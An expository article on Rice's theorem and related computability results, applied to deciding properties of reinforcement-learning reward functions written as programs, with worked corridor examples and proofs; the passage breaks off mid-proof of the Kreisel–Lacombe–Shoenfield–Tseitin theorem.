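# Rice's Theorem and the Undecidable Properties of Reward Functions Written as Code

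## Reward functions as tables, finite-state machines and programs

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function, and somebody has to write it down. A finite table is enough for small problems, and a finite-state machine, a diagram of states and arrows, can handle tasks with several stages. In most applications, though, the reward function is a computer program.

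The choice of representation greatly affects how hard the reward is to check. A computer can settle most questions about a table by going through its entries. When the reward is a program, Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, rules out a general algorithm for nearly every question about what the program computes, however fast the computer.

### The decision process

An agent in an environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The discount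 factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every starting state. To find one, it is enough to know q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

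q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · max q\*(s′, a′) ),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the largest q\*. Toro Icarte and colleagues allow γ = 1, but on a run that never ends the sum can then grow without limit, so γ below 1 is the safer assumption.

### One task in three forms

A corridor has three cells, with keys in the left cell and a locked door in the right. A robot starts in the middle cell and can move left or right, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is. When the robot enters the left cell, it picks up a key unless it already has one. When it enters the right cell with a key, it opens the door and earns a reward of 1. The key then stays in the lock and the door shuts, so the robot has to go back for another key.

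A tabular reward is a finite list with one number for each transition (state, action, next state). Suppose the state is just the robot's cell. The table then has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 entries, of which only six describe possible moves. The problem is the entry for moving right from the middle to the door. If it is 1, the robot does best by shuttling between the middle and the door without ever touching a key. At γ = 0.9 this yields a return of 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.26, even though the robot never opens the door. If the entry is 0, the robot gets no reward for opening the door. No other number works, because the correct reward for this move is 1 on some occasions and 0 on others.

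Adding "has key" to the state fixes this. There are now six states, each combining a cell with whether the agent has the key, and the table gives a reward of 1 for only one transition, from (middle, key) to (door, no key). Under the best policy, the agent fetches the key first. It receives its first reward on the third step and another every four steps after that, for a return of γ² + γ⁶ + γ¹⁰ + …, or about 2.36 at γ = 0.9.

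Rebuilding the environment's states for each new task is clumsy, and a reward machine avoids it by keeping the memory in a separate device. Toro Icarte and colleagues first proposed reward machines in 2018, so that an agent could see the structure of its task and learn faster, but the same structure is handy for checking. A reward machine has a finite set U of machine states with a starting state u₀, and an alphabet of labels for events in the environment. A transition function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state when label σ arrives in machine state u, and an output function δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward. The link to the environment is a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which turns each step into a label. (This is what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine. Their general version outputs a whole reward function at each step, and both versions may have terminal states that end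 the episode.)

For the corridor, two machine states are enough:

| Machine state | Label "key" | Label "door" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | go to u₁, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
| u₁ (has key) | stay, pay 0 | go to u₀, pay 1 | stay, pay 0 |

The agent has to know the machine state as well as its own position. A deterministic policy that looks only at the cell always leaves the middle in the same direction, so it reaches the keys or the door but never both, and earns nothing. This is the reason for the product MDP, the decision process whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Its transition probabilities are

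p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and its reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Three cells and two machine states give six product states, the same six as in the repaired table. Any policy earns the same expected return in the product as it does in the environment with the machine attached, as Toro Icarte and colleagues observe. So a procedure that checks tables also checks reward machines, provided somebody builds the product first.

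A machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current transition. With more states, it can tell histories apart using a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns that finite-state machines recognise. The running example in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) is a patrol task in which a robot has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order. Given the label sequence AAABC, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ on the first A, stays there through the repeated As, and then moves to u₂ on B and u₃ on C. A finite machine cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can keep track of how many times the robot has visited a given state. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, which is enough for tasks like retracing a path out of a maze.

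The third form is a reward program: a program in a general-purpose language that takes a state, a transition or a history and returns a rational number. (Computers can store and compare rationals exactly, and ordinary floating-point values are rationals too.) Here the input is the list of labels so far, and the output is the reward for the latest step:

```
def reward(history):
    has_key = False
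    pay = 0
    for event in history:
        pay = 0
        if event == "key":
            has_key = True
        elif event == "door" and has_key:
            pay = 1
            has_key = False
    return pay
```

The three forms agree on this task, but they differ in what else the author could have written. The loop could keep a counter with no upper limit, call a physics simulator, or run another program and set the reward according to its output. It could also contain a mistake that keeps it from ever returning a number.

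### Reward code and who writes it

Agents learn from reward functions, but as Toro Icarte and colleagues put it, "someone must program those reward functions", and people find it hard. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

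Eureka, presented at a 2024 conference, gives GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes reward functions in Python. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policy with the task's own success measure. It then gives GPT-4 the best candidate and a text summary of how each component of the reward behaved during training, and GPT-4 writes a new batch. Each run has five rounds of 16 candidates, so five runs per environment produce 400 reward programs for a single task. Eureka's programs are free-form, whereas an earlier system, Language to Rewards, had a model set the parameters of reward components that people had defined by hand.

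Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat expert human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since in their breakdown Eureka matches or exceeds the human reward on 24 tasks, all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. The result is still strong for 2023, and others built on it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Text2Reward, which refines reward programs from human feedback and matches or beats expert-written ones on most of 17 tasks. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, also describe CARD, which revises reward code from recorded behaviour without retraining an agent each time, and work that derives reward functions from video. Reward code has also spread beyond robots. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines rewards for agents that write software, including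 a verifier based on tests.

Tayal and colleagues say that reward code has to compile, run and match the intent behind it. Getting the code to run is easier than matching the intent. Eureka's first drafts sometimes crashed, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, credits Eureka with a real check on intent because it ranks candidates by the task's own measure. The survey found less checking in two systems whose models write constraints for robots, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep. Code-as-Monitor tests only that its generated code runs, and neither system compares the generated constraint with what the task requires.

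Even Eureka's check covers only the situations that came up while the trained policies were being scored. The sample reward program that Ma and colleagues print, for a robot hand turning an object, includes a term named "angular velocity penalty". The term is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and then equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is about 0.95 at a speed of 0.51 and about 0.0006 at a speed of 2. The program therefore penalises an object that turns slightly too fast and hardly penalises one that turns far too fast. A careful reader can catch this in a twenty-line program, but with hundreds of candidates per task, it is natural to want a tool that can analyse the code and determine its properties.

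### Decidable questions and the halting problem

Computability theory studies which tools of that kind can exist. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible input, such as "is this number prime?" or "does this program ever return a negative number?" The problem is decidable if one algorithm always stops with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops on every yes case but may run forever on a no case, so that while it is still running, an observer can't tell whether the answer is no or the algorithm needs more time. If both a problem and its negation are semi-decidable, the problem is decidable, because the two algorithms can run side by side until one stops.

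A claim that no algorithm exists needs a definition of "algorithm". The standard one is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape for memory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything computable. Python programs with unlimited memory can compute the same things, so "no algorithm" and "no program" mean the same thing.

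The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about q, so no such H can exist.

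Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the self-referential argument nor the word "halt" in that paper. Turing's machines run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no procedure can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still accept that Turing "essentially proved" the result, because the step from printing to halting is so small. Any program can be changed to print the symbol when, and only when, it would have halted, so a procedure that could predict the printing could also predict the halting.

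That small step is an example of a reduction, the standard way to show that a further problem is undecidable. A reduction mechanically translates every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. If the halting problem translates into some question about reward programs, then an algorithm for the reward question would also decide halting, so no such algorithm exists. The halting problem is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait for it to halt, but the question of whether a program runs forever is not semi-decidable.

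### An endless corridor and five questions

The three-cell corridor is too small for these reductions, because a reward program that looks only at single transitions has only a few possible inputs there. The simplest environment without that limit is a line of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. The agent starts in cell 0. The action "go" moves it to the next cell, and "stop" ends the episode. This environment drops the requirement that S be finite but keeps the rest of the definition of an MDP.

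If "go" gives no reward and "stop" in cell n gives a reward of R(n), then stopping in cell n gives a return of γⁿR(n), and a deterministic policy only determines where to stop, if anywhere. No finite table can list R(n) for every cell of an endless line, but a short program can compute it. The cell number represents any quantity without a fixed upper limit, such as the length of a history or of a text that the agent writes.

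Five questions about a reward come up often enough in a safety review to be worth automating:

1. Is there a limit to how much the reward can pay? Without one, a small chance of an enormous payment can outweigh every penalty that the designer put in.
2. If there is a highest value, can anything the agent does actually reach it? If nothing can, there may be no optimal policy, and a safety argument about "what the optimal agent would do" has no subject.
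3. Do two rewards favour the same policies? A reviewer who approved last month's reward wants to know whether the approval still holds for the rewritten one.
4. Is one reward just the other plus potential-based shaping, that is, an added term γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for some function Φ of states? Designers add such terms as hints to speed up learning, and under standard conditions hints of this form leave the optimal policies alone.
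5. Does the reward depend only on the state that the agent and its overseers can observe? If it doesn't, two moments that look identical in the logs can earn different rewards, and nobody reading the logs can tell why.

Some of the answers are easy to work out on paper. Eureka's printed reward adds 0.5 times one term and 0.3 times another and subtracts 0.2 times the penalty. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total stays between −0.2 and 0.8. It is less clear whether the hand can ever earn the full 0.8, because a fingertip would have to be at the exact point that the simulator records as the object's position. The key-and-door reward fails the fifth question if the logs record only the robot's cell, and passes it if they also record whether the robot has a key.

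## Rice's theorem and how to apply it to a reward program

Finding the range of Eureka's sample reward took one line of arithmetic, because the program was short and each term had obvious limits. A checking tool would have to find the range of every reward program it was given. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that for nearly every question about what a program computes, no tool can answer correctly for every program. Most of the paper came from Henry Gordon Rice's doctoral thesis at Syracuse University.

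### The theorem

A program may run forever on some inputs, so it computes a partial function, which may have no value at some inputs. A partial function is computable if some program computes it. We can list all programs in some order, for example by length and then alphabetically, and let φₑ be the partial function that program number e computes. Every computable partial function appears in this list infinitely many times because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out, one can always pad a program with instructions that cancel each other out.

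Now let C be a set of partial computable functions, such as all those whose values never exceed 10. The programs for these functions form what logicians call an index set:

I_C = { e : φₑ ∈ C }.

Rice's theorem is that I_C is decidable only if C is empty or C contains every partial computable function.

Rice's theorem allows a checker that decides whether a program computes a function in the set C only in two trivial cases. If C is empty, the checker can always output "no", and if C contains every function a program can compute, it can always output "yes". No checker exists for any other C, even one with a single member. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the set containing only the function that takes n to n + 1. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it correctly adds 1.

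### The proof

Suppose that C is neither empty nor complete, and that some algorithm D decides I_C. The proof turns D into an algorithm that decides the halting problem, and no such algorithm exists.

1. Consider a program that loops forever on every input. The function it computes, written ⊥, has no values at all, and it either belongs to C or doesn't. Assume that it doesn't. (If it does, work with the functions outside C instead and swap D's "yes" and "no".) In symbols: ⊥ ∉ C.
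2. Since C is not empty, pick a function g in C and a program G that computes it. In symbols: φ_G = g and g ∈ C.
3. Take any machine M and any input w. Write a program T that first runs M on w, throws the result away, and then runs G on T's own input x. In symbols: φ_T(x) = g(x) if M halts on w, and φ_T(x) has no value otherwise.
4. If M halts on w, then T is slower than G but returns the same values. If M runs forever, T never gets past its first line. In symbols: if M halts on w then φ_T = g ∈ C, and if it doesn't then φ_T = ⊥ ∉ C.
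5. To find out whether M halts on w, write down T and run D on it. In symbols: D(T) = "yes" if and only if M halts on w.

The proof doesn't require running T, only constructing it, which a computer can do by pasting M, w and G into a template. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the proof, the s-m-n theorem guarantees this. The argument also depends on C being a set of functions, not programs. T and G are different texts, and D must give the same answer for both only because they compute the same function when M halts.

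Step 1 is slightly unsatisfying because the proof gives no method for finding out whether ⊥ is inside C or outside it. Brossard's *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) removes this step by starting from Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every such equation.

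Brossard's construction takes two programs, e₁ with the property and e₀ without it, and a polynomial p. Program S₁ tries every combination of whole numbers in turn until it finds a solution of p = 0, then behaves like e₁. Program S₀ does the same search, then behaves like e₀. With p = x² − y² − z² − 1 the search ends at (1, 0, 0), and with p = x² + 1 it never ends. If a checker for the property existed, it would output "yes" for S₁ and "no" for S₀ whenever p = 0 has a solution. If there is no solution, both programs search forever, so they compute the same function and the checker would give the same answer for both. Comparing the two answers would therefore show whether the equation has a solution, regardless of whether ⊥ has the property.

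Brossard verified the proof in Rocq, software that checks every logical step, with the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem as the only outside assumption. The undecidability of halting follows as a special case, with "halts on input 0" as the property. This second route to Rice's theorem doesn't avoid halting altogether, because Dominique Larchey-Wendling and Yannick Forster's earlier Rocq proof of the assumption uses a chain of reductions that includes the halting of simple machines.

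### Applying the theorem in four steps

To apply the theorem to a question about reward programs, one must (1) fix the program's inputs and outputs, (2) write the question as a set of functions, (3) check that the question is extensional, and (4) name one program that has the property and one that lacks it. An example is the question of whether a reward ever exceeds 10 in the endless corridor, where stopping in cell n gives a reward of R(n).

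If the code reads a clock, a file or a random number generator, those readings are inputs too. If only the state counted as input, the same state could produce different rewards, and the program would not compute a function of the state. The definition also needs a rule for crashes, which could count either as a special output or as no output. In this example the input is the cell number, the output is a rational number, and a crash counts as no output.

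Rice's theorem is about functions on whole numbers, but reward programs take states or histories and return rationals. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) dealt with the same mismatch in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they proved a version of the theorem for networks that turn one sequence of rational vectors into another. They fixed a computable one-to-one coding between such sequences and the whole numbers. The coding turns a number into a sequence, the network processes the sequence, and the coding turns the result back into a number. The same method works for a list of event labels or a state vector.

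The theorem also requires a compiler from the programming language to Turing machines and another one back, a condition Dantsin and Wolpert state in general form. Python with unlimited memory qualifies, and *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) contains a proof written directly for functions in C. The theorem doesn't apply to tabular rewards or reward machines, because an arbitrary Turing machine can't be compiled into a finite table.

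Next comes the set of functions. The obvious choice is

C₁₀ = { f : f(n) ≤ 10 for every n at which f has a value }.

A program that never returns anything belongs to C₁₀, because it never pays more than 10. A reviewer who also wants the program to return a reward in every cell is asking about a smaller set,

C′₁₀ = { f : for every n, f(n) has a value and f(n) ≤ 10 }.

The English phrase "never exceeds 10" fits both, so it is worth choosing before going further.

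A property of programs is extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. In symbols, φₘ = φₙ implies that m has the property if and only if n has it. A property isn't extensional if a rewrite that leaves every output unchanged, such as renaming variables, adding pointless loops or making the code much slower, could change whether a program has it. Membership of C₁₀ depends only on the values f(n), so no such rewrite can affect it.

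The last step is usually the easiest. The program `return 0` is in C₁₀ and `return 11` is not. But some questions fail this step, such as "does the program give the same reward when called twice on the same input?" Once the clock and the random numbers count as inputs, every program has this property, so a checker that always outputs "yes" is correct, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

"The reward never exceeds 10" passes all four steps, so no algorithm can decide it for every reward program. The proof even supplies the programs on which any proposed checker must fail. Since ⊥ belongs to C₁₀, the roles in step 1 of the proof are the swapped ones, and G is a program outside C₁₀:

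```
def reward(n):
    M(w)          # run machine M on input w
    return 11
```

This reward never exceeds 10 exactly when M runs forever on w. For C′₁₀, which excludes ⊥, the last line should be `return 0`, so that the program has the property exactly when M halts on w.

### Questions about the code itself

Many useful questions about a reward program fail the extensionality check. Each of the three below has different answers for a pair of programs that both return 0 on every input.

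| Question | Answer "no" | Answer "yes" | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code contain a loop? | `return 0` | an empty loop, then `return 0` | Parse the code |
| Does it return within 1,000 steps on input 0? | count to 2,000, then `return 0` | `return 0` | Run it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it mention the variable `clock`? | `return 0` | `unused = clock`, then `return 0` | Search the text |

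Rice's theorem doesn't apply to any of these, and all three are decidable. Dantsin and Wolpert use running time as their example of an intensional property, which is a property of the algorithm rather than of the function it computes.

An intensional question can still be undecidable. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether any run of the program reads `clock`, as opposed to whether the word appears in the text. If the program's first line is `M(w)` and its second is `unused = clock`, and M itself never reads `clock`, then some run reads `clock` exactly when M halts on w. The question is therefore as hard as the halting problem, but proving this takes a reduction separate from Rice's theorem.

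Other intensional questions are decidable for less obvious reasons. One example, from Harvey Mudd College lecture slides, is whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. An algorithm can decide this because a machine that stays within 500 cells has only finitely many combinations of tape contents, head position and internal state. The algorithm runs the machine until it uses a 501st cell, halts, or repeats a combination. A machine that repeats a combination will go round the same cycle forever, so it will never use more tape.

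A reviewer can sometimes answer an undecidable question about a reward function by checking a decidable property of its code. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the reward ever changes when only the clock reading changes. If the clock reading is treated as an input, this property is extensional and only some programs have it, so Rice's theorem applies. But a search of the text can be enough to show that neither the reward program nor anything it calls can read the clock, in which case the reward can't depend on it. Finding `clock` in the code doesn't show that the reward does depend on it, since the code may do nothing with the reading.

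### The step-limited halting test

The reward program built from `M(w)` is somewhat artificial, because it hangs whenever M runs forever. An engineer would notice that in the first minute of training, and might reasonably suspect that the whole difficulty comes from programs that hang. It doesn't. Instead of running M to the end, a program can run it for a limited number of steps and report whether it has stopped:

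```
def halted_by(n):
    c = start(M, w)
    for i in range(n):
        if not halted(c):
            c = step(M, c)
    return 1 if halted(c) else 0
```

Here c is a complete snapshot of M, consisting of its tape, head position and internal state. The function `start` produces the first snapshot, and `step` computes the next one. M and its input w are fixed inside the program, so the program's only input is n.

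This program always halts. Its loop goes round exactly n times, and each round simulates at most one step of M, which takes a finite amount of work. If M stops after exactly 7 steps, the outputs for n = 0 to 6 are 0 and every later output is 1. If M never stops, every output is 0. So

M halts on w if and only if halted_by(n) = 1 for some n.

Computability theory uses this device throughout. Course slides from Florida State University write it as the predicate STP(x, n, t), which is true if program n stops on input x within t steps. They include a proof that every semi-decidable set has the form "all x for which some t makes a simple test true", with STP as the test. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy checks whether a record of a whole computation is a valid halting run of a given program.

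To get a reward program out of the test, change its last line. With

```
    return 11 if halted(c) else 0
```

stopping in cell n of the endless corridor pays 11 if M has halted within n steps, and nothing otherwise. Some cell pays more than 10 exactly when M halts. A checker for "never exceeds 10" would therefore decide halting even if nobody ever gave it a program that hangs. Every later reduction in the report takes these six lines and replaces the last one, with a return value chosen to suit the question.

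Ordinary testing can also fail on the same program. If M needs a trillion steps to stop, the first trillion cells, numbered from 0, all give a reward of 0, and the reward looks harmless in any test that a team could practically run. A tester can't pick a safe number of cells in advance, because a program that computed such a number for every M would solve the halting problem.

### What a search can confirm or refute

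Undecidable questions differ in how much a search can achieve, and logicians classify them by the pattern of "some" and "every" in their definitions. Suppose for now that the reward program R always halts, so we can compute R(n) for any n.

| Level | Pattern | Example | What a search can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some n passes a test | some cell pays more than 10 | confirm it |
| Π1 | every n passes a test | no cell pays more than 10 | refute it |
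| Σ2 | for some N, every n passes a test | every cell from some N onwards pays 0 | neither, in general |

The "test" must be something that an algorithm can check for each particular n (and N), such as R(n) > 10.

A Σ1 question is one where a single input can prove that the answer is yes, such as whether R ever returns a value above 10. A program can compute R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, stopping at the first value above 10. It runs forever if there is no such value, so Σ1 is the same as semi-decidable.

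A Π1 statement is the negation of a Σ1 statement, so it is true if no input refutes it. Most safety claims have this form, because they assert that something never happens. A search can disprove such a claim by finding one bad cell, but it can't prove the claim by finding good ones, because there are always more cells to check. No cleverer method can confirm all true claims of this form either. For the reward built from the step-limited halting test, an algorithm that could confirm "never exceeds 10" whenever it was true could also confirm that M runs forever whenever it does, and that problem isn't semi-decidable.

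A search may never settle a Σ2 question, whether the statement is true or false. To test whether the corridor gives a reward of 0 from some cell onwards, a search can start with the guess N = 0 and look for a cell with a nonzero reward. If cell 40 has one, the search raises the guess to N = 41 and continues. If the statement is true, the guess changes only finitely often and ends up correct, but we can't tell which change is the last. If it is false, the guess keeps rising forever, and we can never rule out that it is about to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places one Σ2 question, whether a program returns a value on only finitely many inputs, strictly above the halting problem, so even a device that answered every question about halting could not decide it.

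For programs that might hang, the search has to cover time as well as inputs, because R may never return on input 0. The search can run input 0 for one step, then inputs 0 and 1 for two steps each, then inputs 0 to 2 for three steps each, and so on, so that every input eventually gets any given number of steps. "Some returned value exceeds 10" is then still Σ1, with "some cell and some number of steps" in place of "some cell", and membership of C₁₀ is still Π1. But C′₁₀ also requires an answer in every cell, so it has the pattern "for every n, some number of steps is enough". That pattern is Π2, the class of complements of Σ2 sets, so a small difference in how one reads "never exceeds 10" moves the question up a level.

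### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

Rice's theorem rules out checkers that are always right and always stop. A reviewer might settle for a tool that only semi-decides the property, which means it confirms the property from the code whenever it holds. The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes exactly which extensional properties allow such a tool.

Call a function θ a finite piece of f if θ has values at only finitely many inputs and agrees with f at each of them. If I_C is semi-decidable, then for every partial computable function f,

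f ∈ C if and only if some finite piece of f is in C.

If a tool can confirm a property from code, then finitely many input–output pairs are always enough to confirm it. Rice proved that a suitable list of finite patterns always yields a confirmable property. To confirm it, a tool runs the program, collects its outputs, and stops when they include one of the patterns. Rice only conjectured that every confirmable property arises this way, because no more general procedure seemed possible. Textbooks now give the result as a theorem, and course notes from the University of Pennsylvania call it the extended Rice theorem.

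The proof takes two more reductions, and both use the fact that no algorithm can confirm that a machine runs forever. First suppose that f is in C but none of its finite pieces is. Write this program:

```
def F(n):
    if halted_by(n) == 1:
        loop_forever()
    return f(n)
```

If M never halts, F computes f, which is in C. If M halts after k steps, F returns values only for n below k, so it computes a finite piece of f, which is not in C. An algorithm that confirms membership in C would therefore confirm that M runs forever, which no algorithm can do for every M.

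It remains to show that extending a function in C to more inputs can't take it out of C. Suppose that θ is in C and that f agrees with θ wherever θ has a value, but f is not in C. We can write a program that, on input n, computes θ(n) while in parallel it runs M on w and, if M halts, computes f(n). It returns whichever result arrives first. If M never halts, the program computes θ, which is in C. If M halts, the program computes f, which is not in C. The two results can't conflict because θ and f agree wherever both have values. An algorithm that confirms membership of C would therefore again confirm that M runs forever.

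Rice's theorem follows. If I_C is decidable, then one tool can confirm membership in C and another can confirm non-membership. Either C or its complement contains the function ⊥. Every function results from adding values to ⊥, so the set that contains ⊥ contains every function, and the other set is empty.

The theorem helps identify which properties of a reward program that might hang can be confirmed whenever they hold. A tool can confirm "some cell's reward exceeds 10" by finding a single pair such as (cell 40, reward 12). No tool can always confirm "no returned value exceeds 10", because ⊥, the function that returns no values, has this property but loses it when extended to return 11 in some cell. Nor can a tool always confirm "the program returns a reward in every cell", because no finite part of the function has that property.

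Checking whether a rewritten program computes exactly the same function as last month's is harder still, supposing that last month's returned a reward in every cell. No tool can confirm that the functions match every time they do, because no finite part of the function is the whole function. Nor can any tool detect every mismatch, because ⊥ differs from last month's function but becomes identical to it once the right values are added. A single wrong reward shows that the rewritten program differs, but a program that hangs in a single cell may look as if it just needs more time.

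*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) compares a machine that receives a program with a machine that receives only a running list of input–output pairs. For partial functions, both can decide the same properties and confirm the same properties, even though the code contains the complete rule and a tester has only samples of its behaviour. This result concerns methods that must work for every program, and as Rice wrote, there will still be "special methods for particular functions". The equivalence also depends on allowing programs that may never halt. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that when every program is guaranteed to halt, a machine can confirm some properties from the code that it cannot confirm from the values alone.

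## What guaranteed halting and finite inputs change

Rice's theorem covers every program, including those that never return. A reward function that hangs is useless for training, so the reward programs people use return a number every time. Many also have only finitely many possible inputs, such as images of a fixed size. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four cases.

| | Every run halts | Some runs may never halt |
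|---|---|---|
| Finitely many inputs | All five questions are decidable | Even "is the reward in state 0 equal to 1?" is undecidable |
| Infinitely many inputs | Questions about a few named inputs are decidable, but the five questions are not | Rice's theorem applies in full |

### The four cases

If a program always halts and has finitely many inputs, a checker can run it once on each input and store the results as a tabular reward. If the MDP is also finite, with known rational probabilities and a rational discount factor below 1, an algorithm can answer all five questions from the table. A finite table always has a highest entry, and a search through the environment shows whether the agent can reach it. To compare the optimal policies of two rewards, the algorithm solves the Bellman equation for each. It looks for a shaping function Φ by solving a finite set of linear equations with one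 unknown per state. For the question about observed states, it compares entries that look the same in the logs.

Now drop the guarantee of halting but keep the inputs finite. In the extreme case there is a single state, so the program has one possible input:

```
def reward(s):
    M(w)
    return 1
```

The reward in this state is 1 exactly when M halts on w. Rice's proof needs only one input, so it still works, and every extensional question that has a "yes" program and a "no" program stays undecidable. One of the five questions does become trivial: the returned rewards always have an upper limit, because finitely many inputs can produce only finitely many values. Checking that the program also returns something in every state still requires solving the halting problem.

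Finite inputs make searching easier. In the endless corridor, "The program returns a reward in every state, and none exceeds 10" was a Π2 question, so no search could confirm it. With finitely many states it is Σ1, because a checker can run the program on all of them and wait. The checker gets the whole table of rewards if every run finishes, but waits forever if one doesn't.

Even when reward functions are guaranteed to halt, some of their properties remain undecidable if there are infinitely many inputs. The reduction for "never exceeds 10" uses only the step-limited halting test, which always halts, so that property is still undecidable. If the program returns n instead of 11 once M has stopped, the rewards have an upper limit exactly when M runs forever, so boundedness is undecidable too.

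The remaining case, with infinitely many inputs and no guarantee of halting, is at least as hard as the case with the guarantee. The checker would still have to handle every always-halting program, so any property that is undecidable for those programs is undecidable here too.

### Where Rice's theorem fails

"The reward at state 0 is 1" is an extensional property that `return 1` has and `return 0` lacks, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary programs. But if every program halts, one can decide it by running the program on state 0 and checking whether it returns 1. Rice's theorem as stated is therefore false for always-halting programs.

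Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, systematically compares how undecidable the same questions are for these two classes of function. Primitive recursive functions are those computable with only basic arithmetic, conditionals and loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts. Programs restricted in this way have no `while` loops or unrestricted recursion, so they always halt, and a parser can check that they obey the rules. Partial recursive functions are the ones that general programs compute. The question of whether f(0) = 0 is decidable for primitive recursive functions but Σ1-complete for partial recursive ones, which means it is as hard as any Σ1 question, including halting.

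Guaranteed halting also affects questions that stay undecidable, such as whether a program has exactly one output value. For an always-halting program this question is Π1, since two cells with different rewards refute it. For a program that may hang, the answer is yes only if at least one run finishes and all finished runs agree. No search can confirm or refute this in general.

Rice's proof fails at the step where the decider is given the program T, which starts by running M. If M runs forever, so does T, and a decider that only has to work on always-halting programs may output anything for T, or nothing. A proof of undecidability has to use only programs that always halt, such as the step-limited test.

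### The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem

When halting is guaranteed, a different theorem replaces Rice's. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved it in the late 1950s, as did Grigori Tseitin independently. Suppose an algorithm D correctly decides an extensional property for every always-halting program. Then for each always-halting program f there is a number k such that D gives the same answer for f and for every always-halting program that matches f's outputs on inputs 0 to k.

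Finitely many outputs determine the answer. As Hoyrup and Rojas put it, a machine that gets a program p for f "cannot do better than just running p to evaluate f". The number k may vary from one program to the next. For example, take the question "if the reward in cell 0 is a whole number m, is the reward in cell m equal to 1?" Two outputs are enough to answer it, but the reward in cell 0 determines which other cell to check.

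Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, treats the result under the heading of self-reference, and the proof does use a program that refers to its own text. Suppose that D answers "yes" for f (the "no" case is the same with the answers swapped), and consider this program, written partly in English:

```
def Q(n):
    if D has not answered "yes" for Q within n steps:
        return f(n)
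    k = the number of steps D took
    find h that agrees with f on 0 to k and gets the answer "no"
    return h(n)
```

1. D must answer "yes" for Q. Otherwise Q would never get past its first `return`, so it would compute the same function as f, and D's answer for f is "yes".
2. Let k be the number of steps that D takes on Q. Suppose that some always-halting program agrees with f on inputs 0 to k but gets the answer "no".
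3. Then Q's search succeeds. Q returns f(n) below k and h(n) from k onwards, and since f and h agree up to k, Q computes exactly the same function as h.
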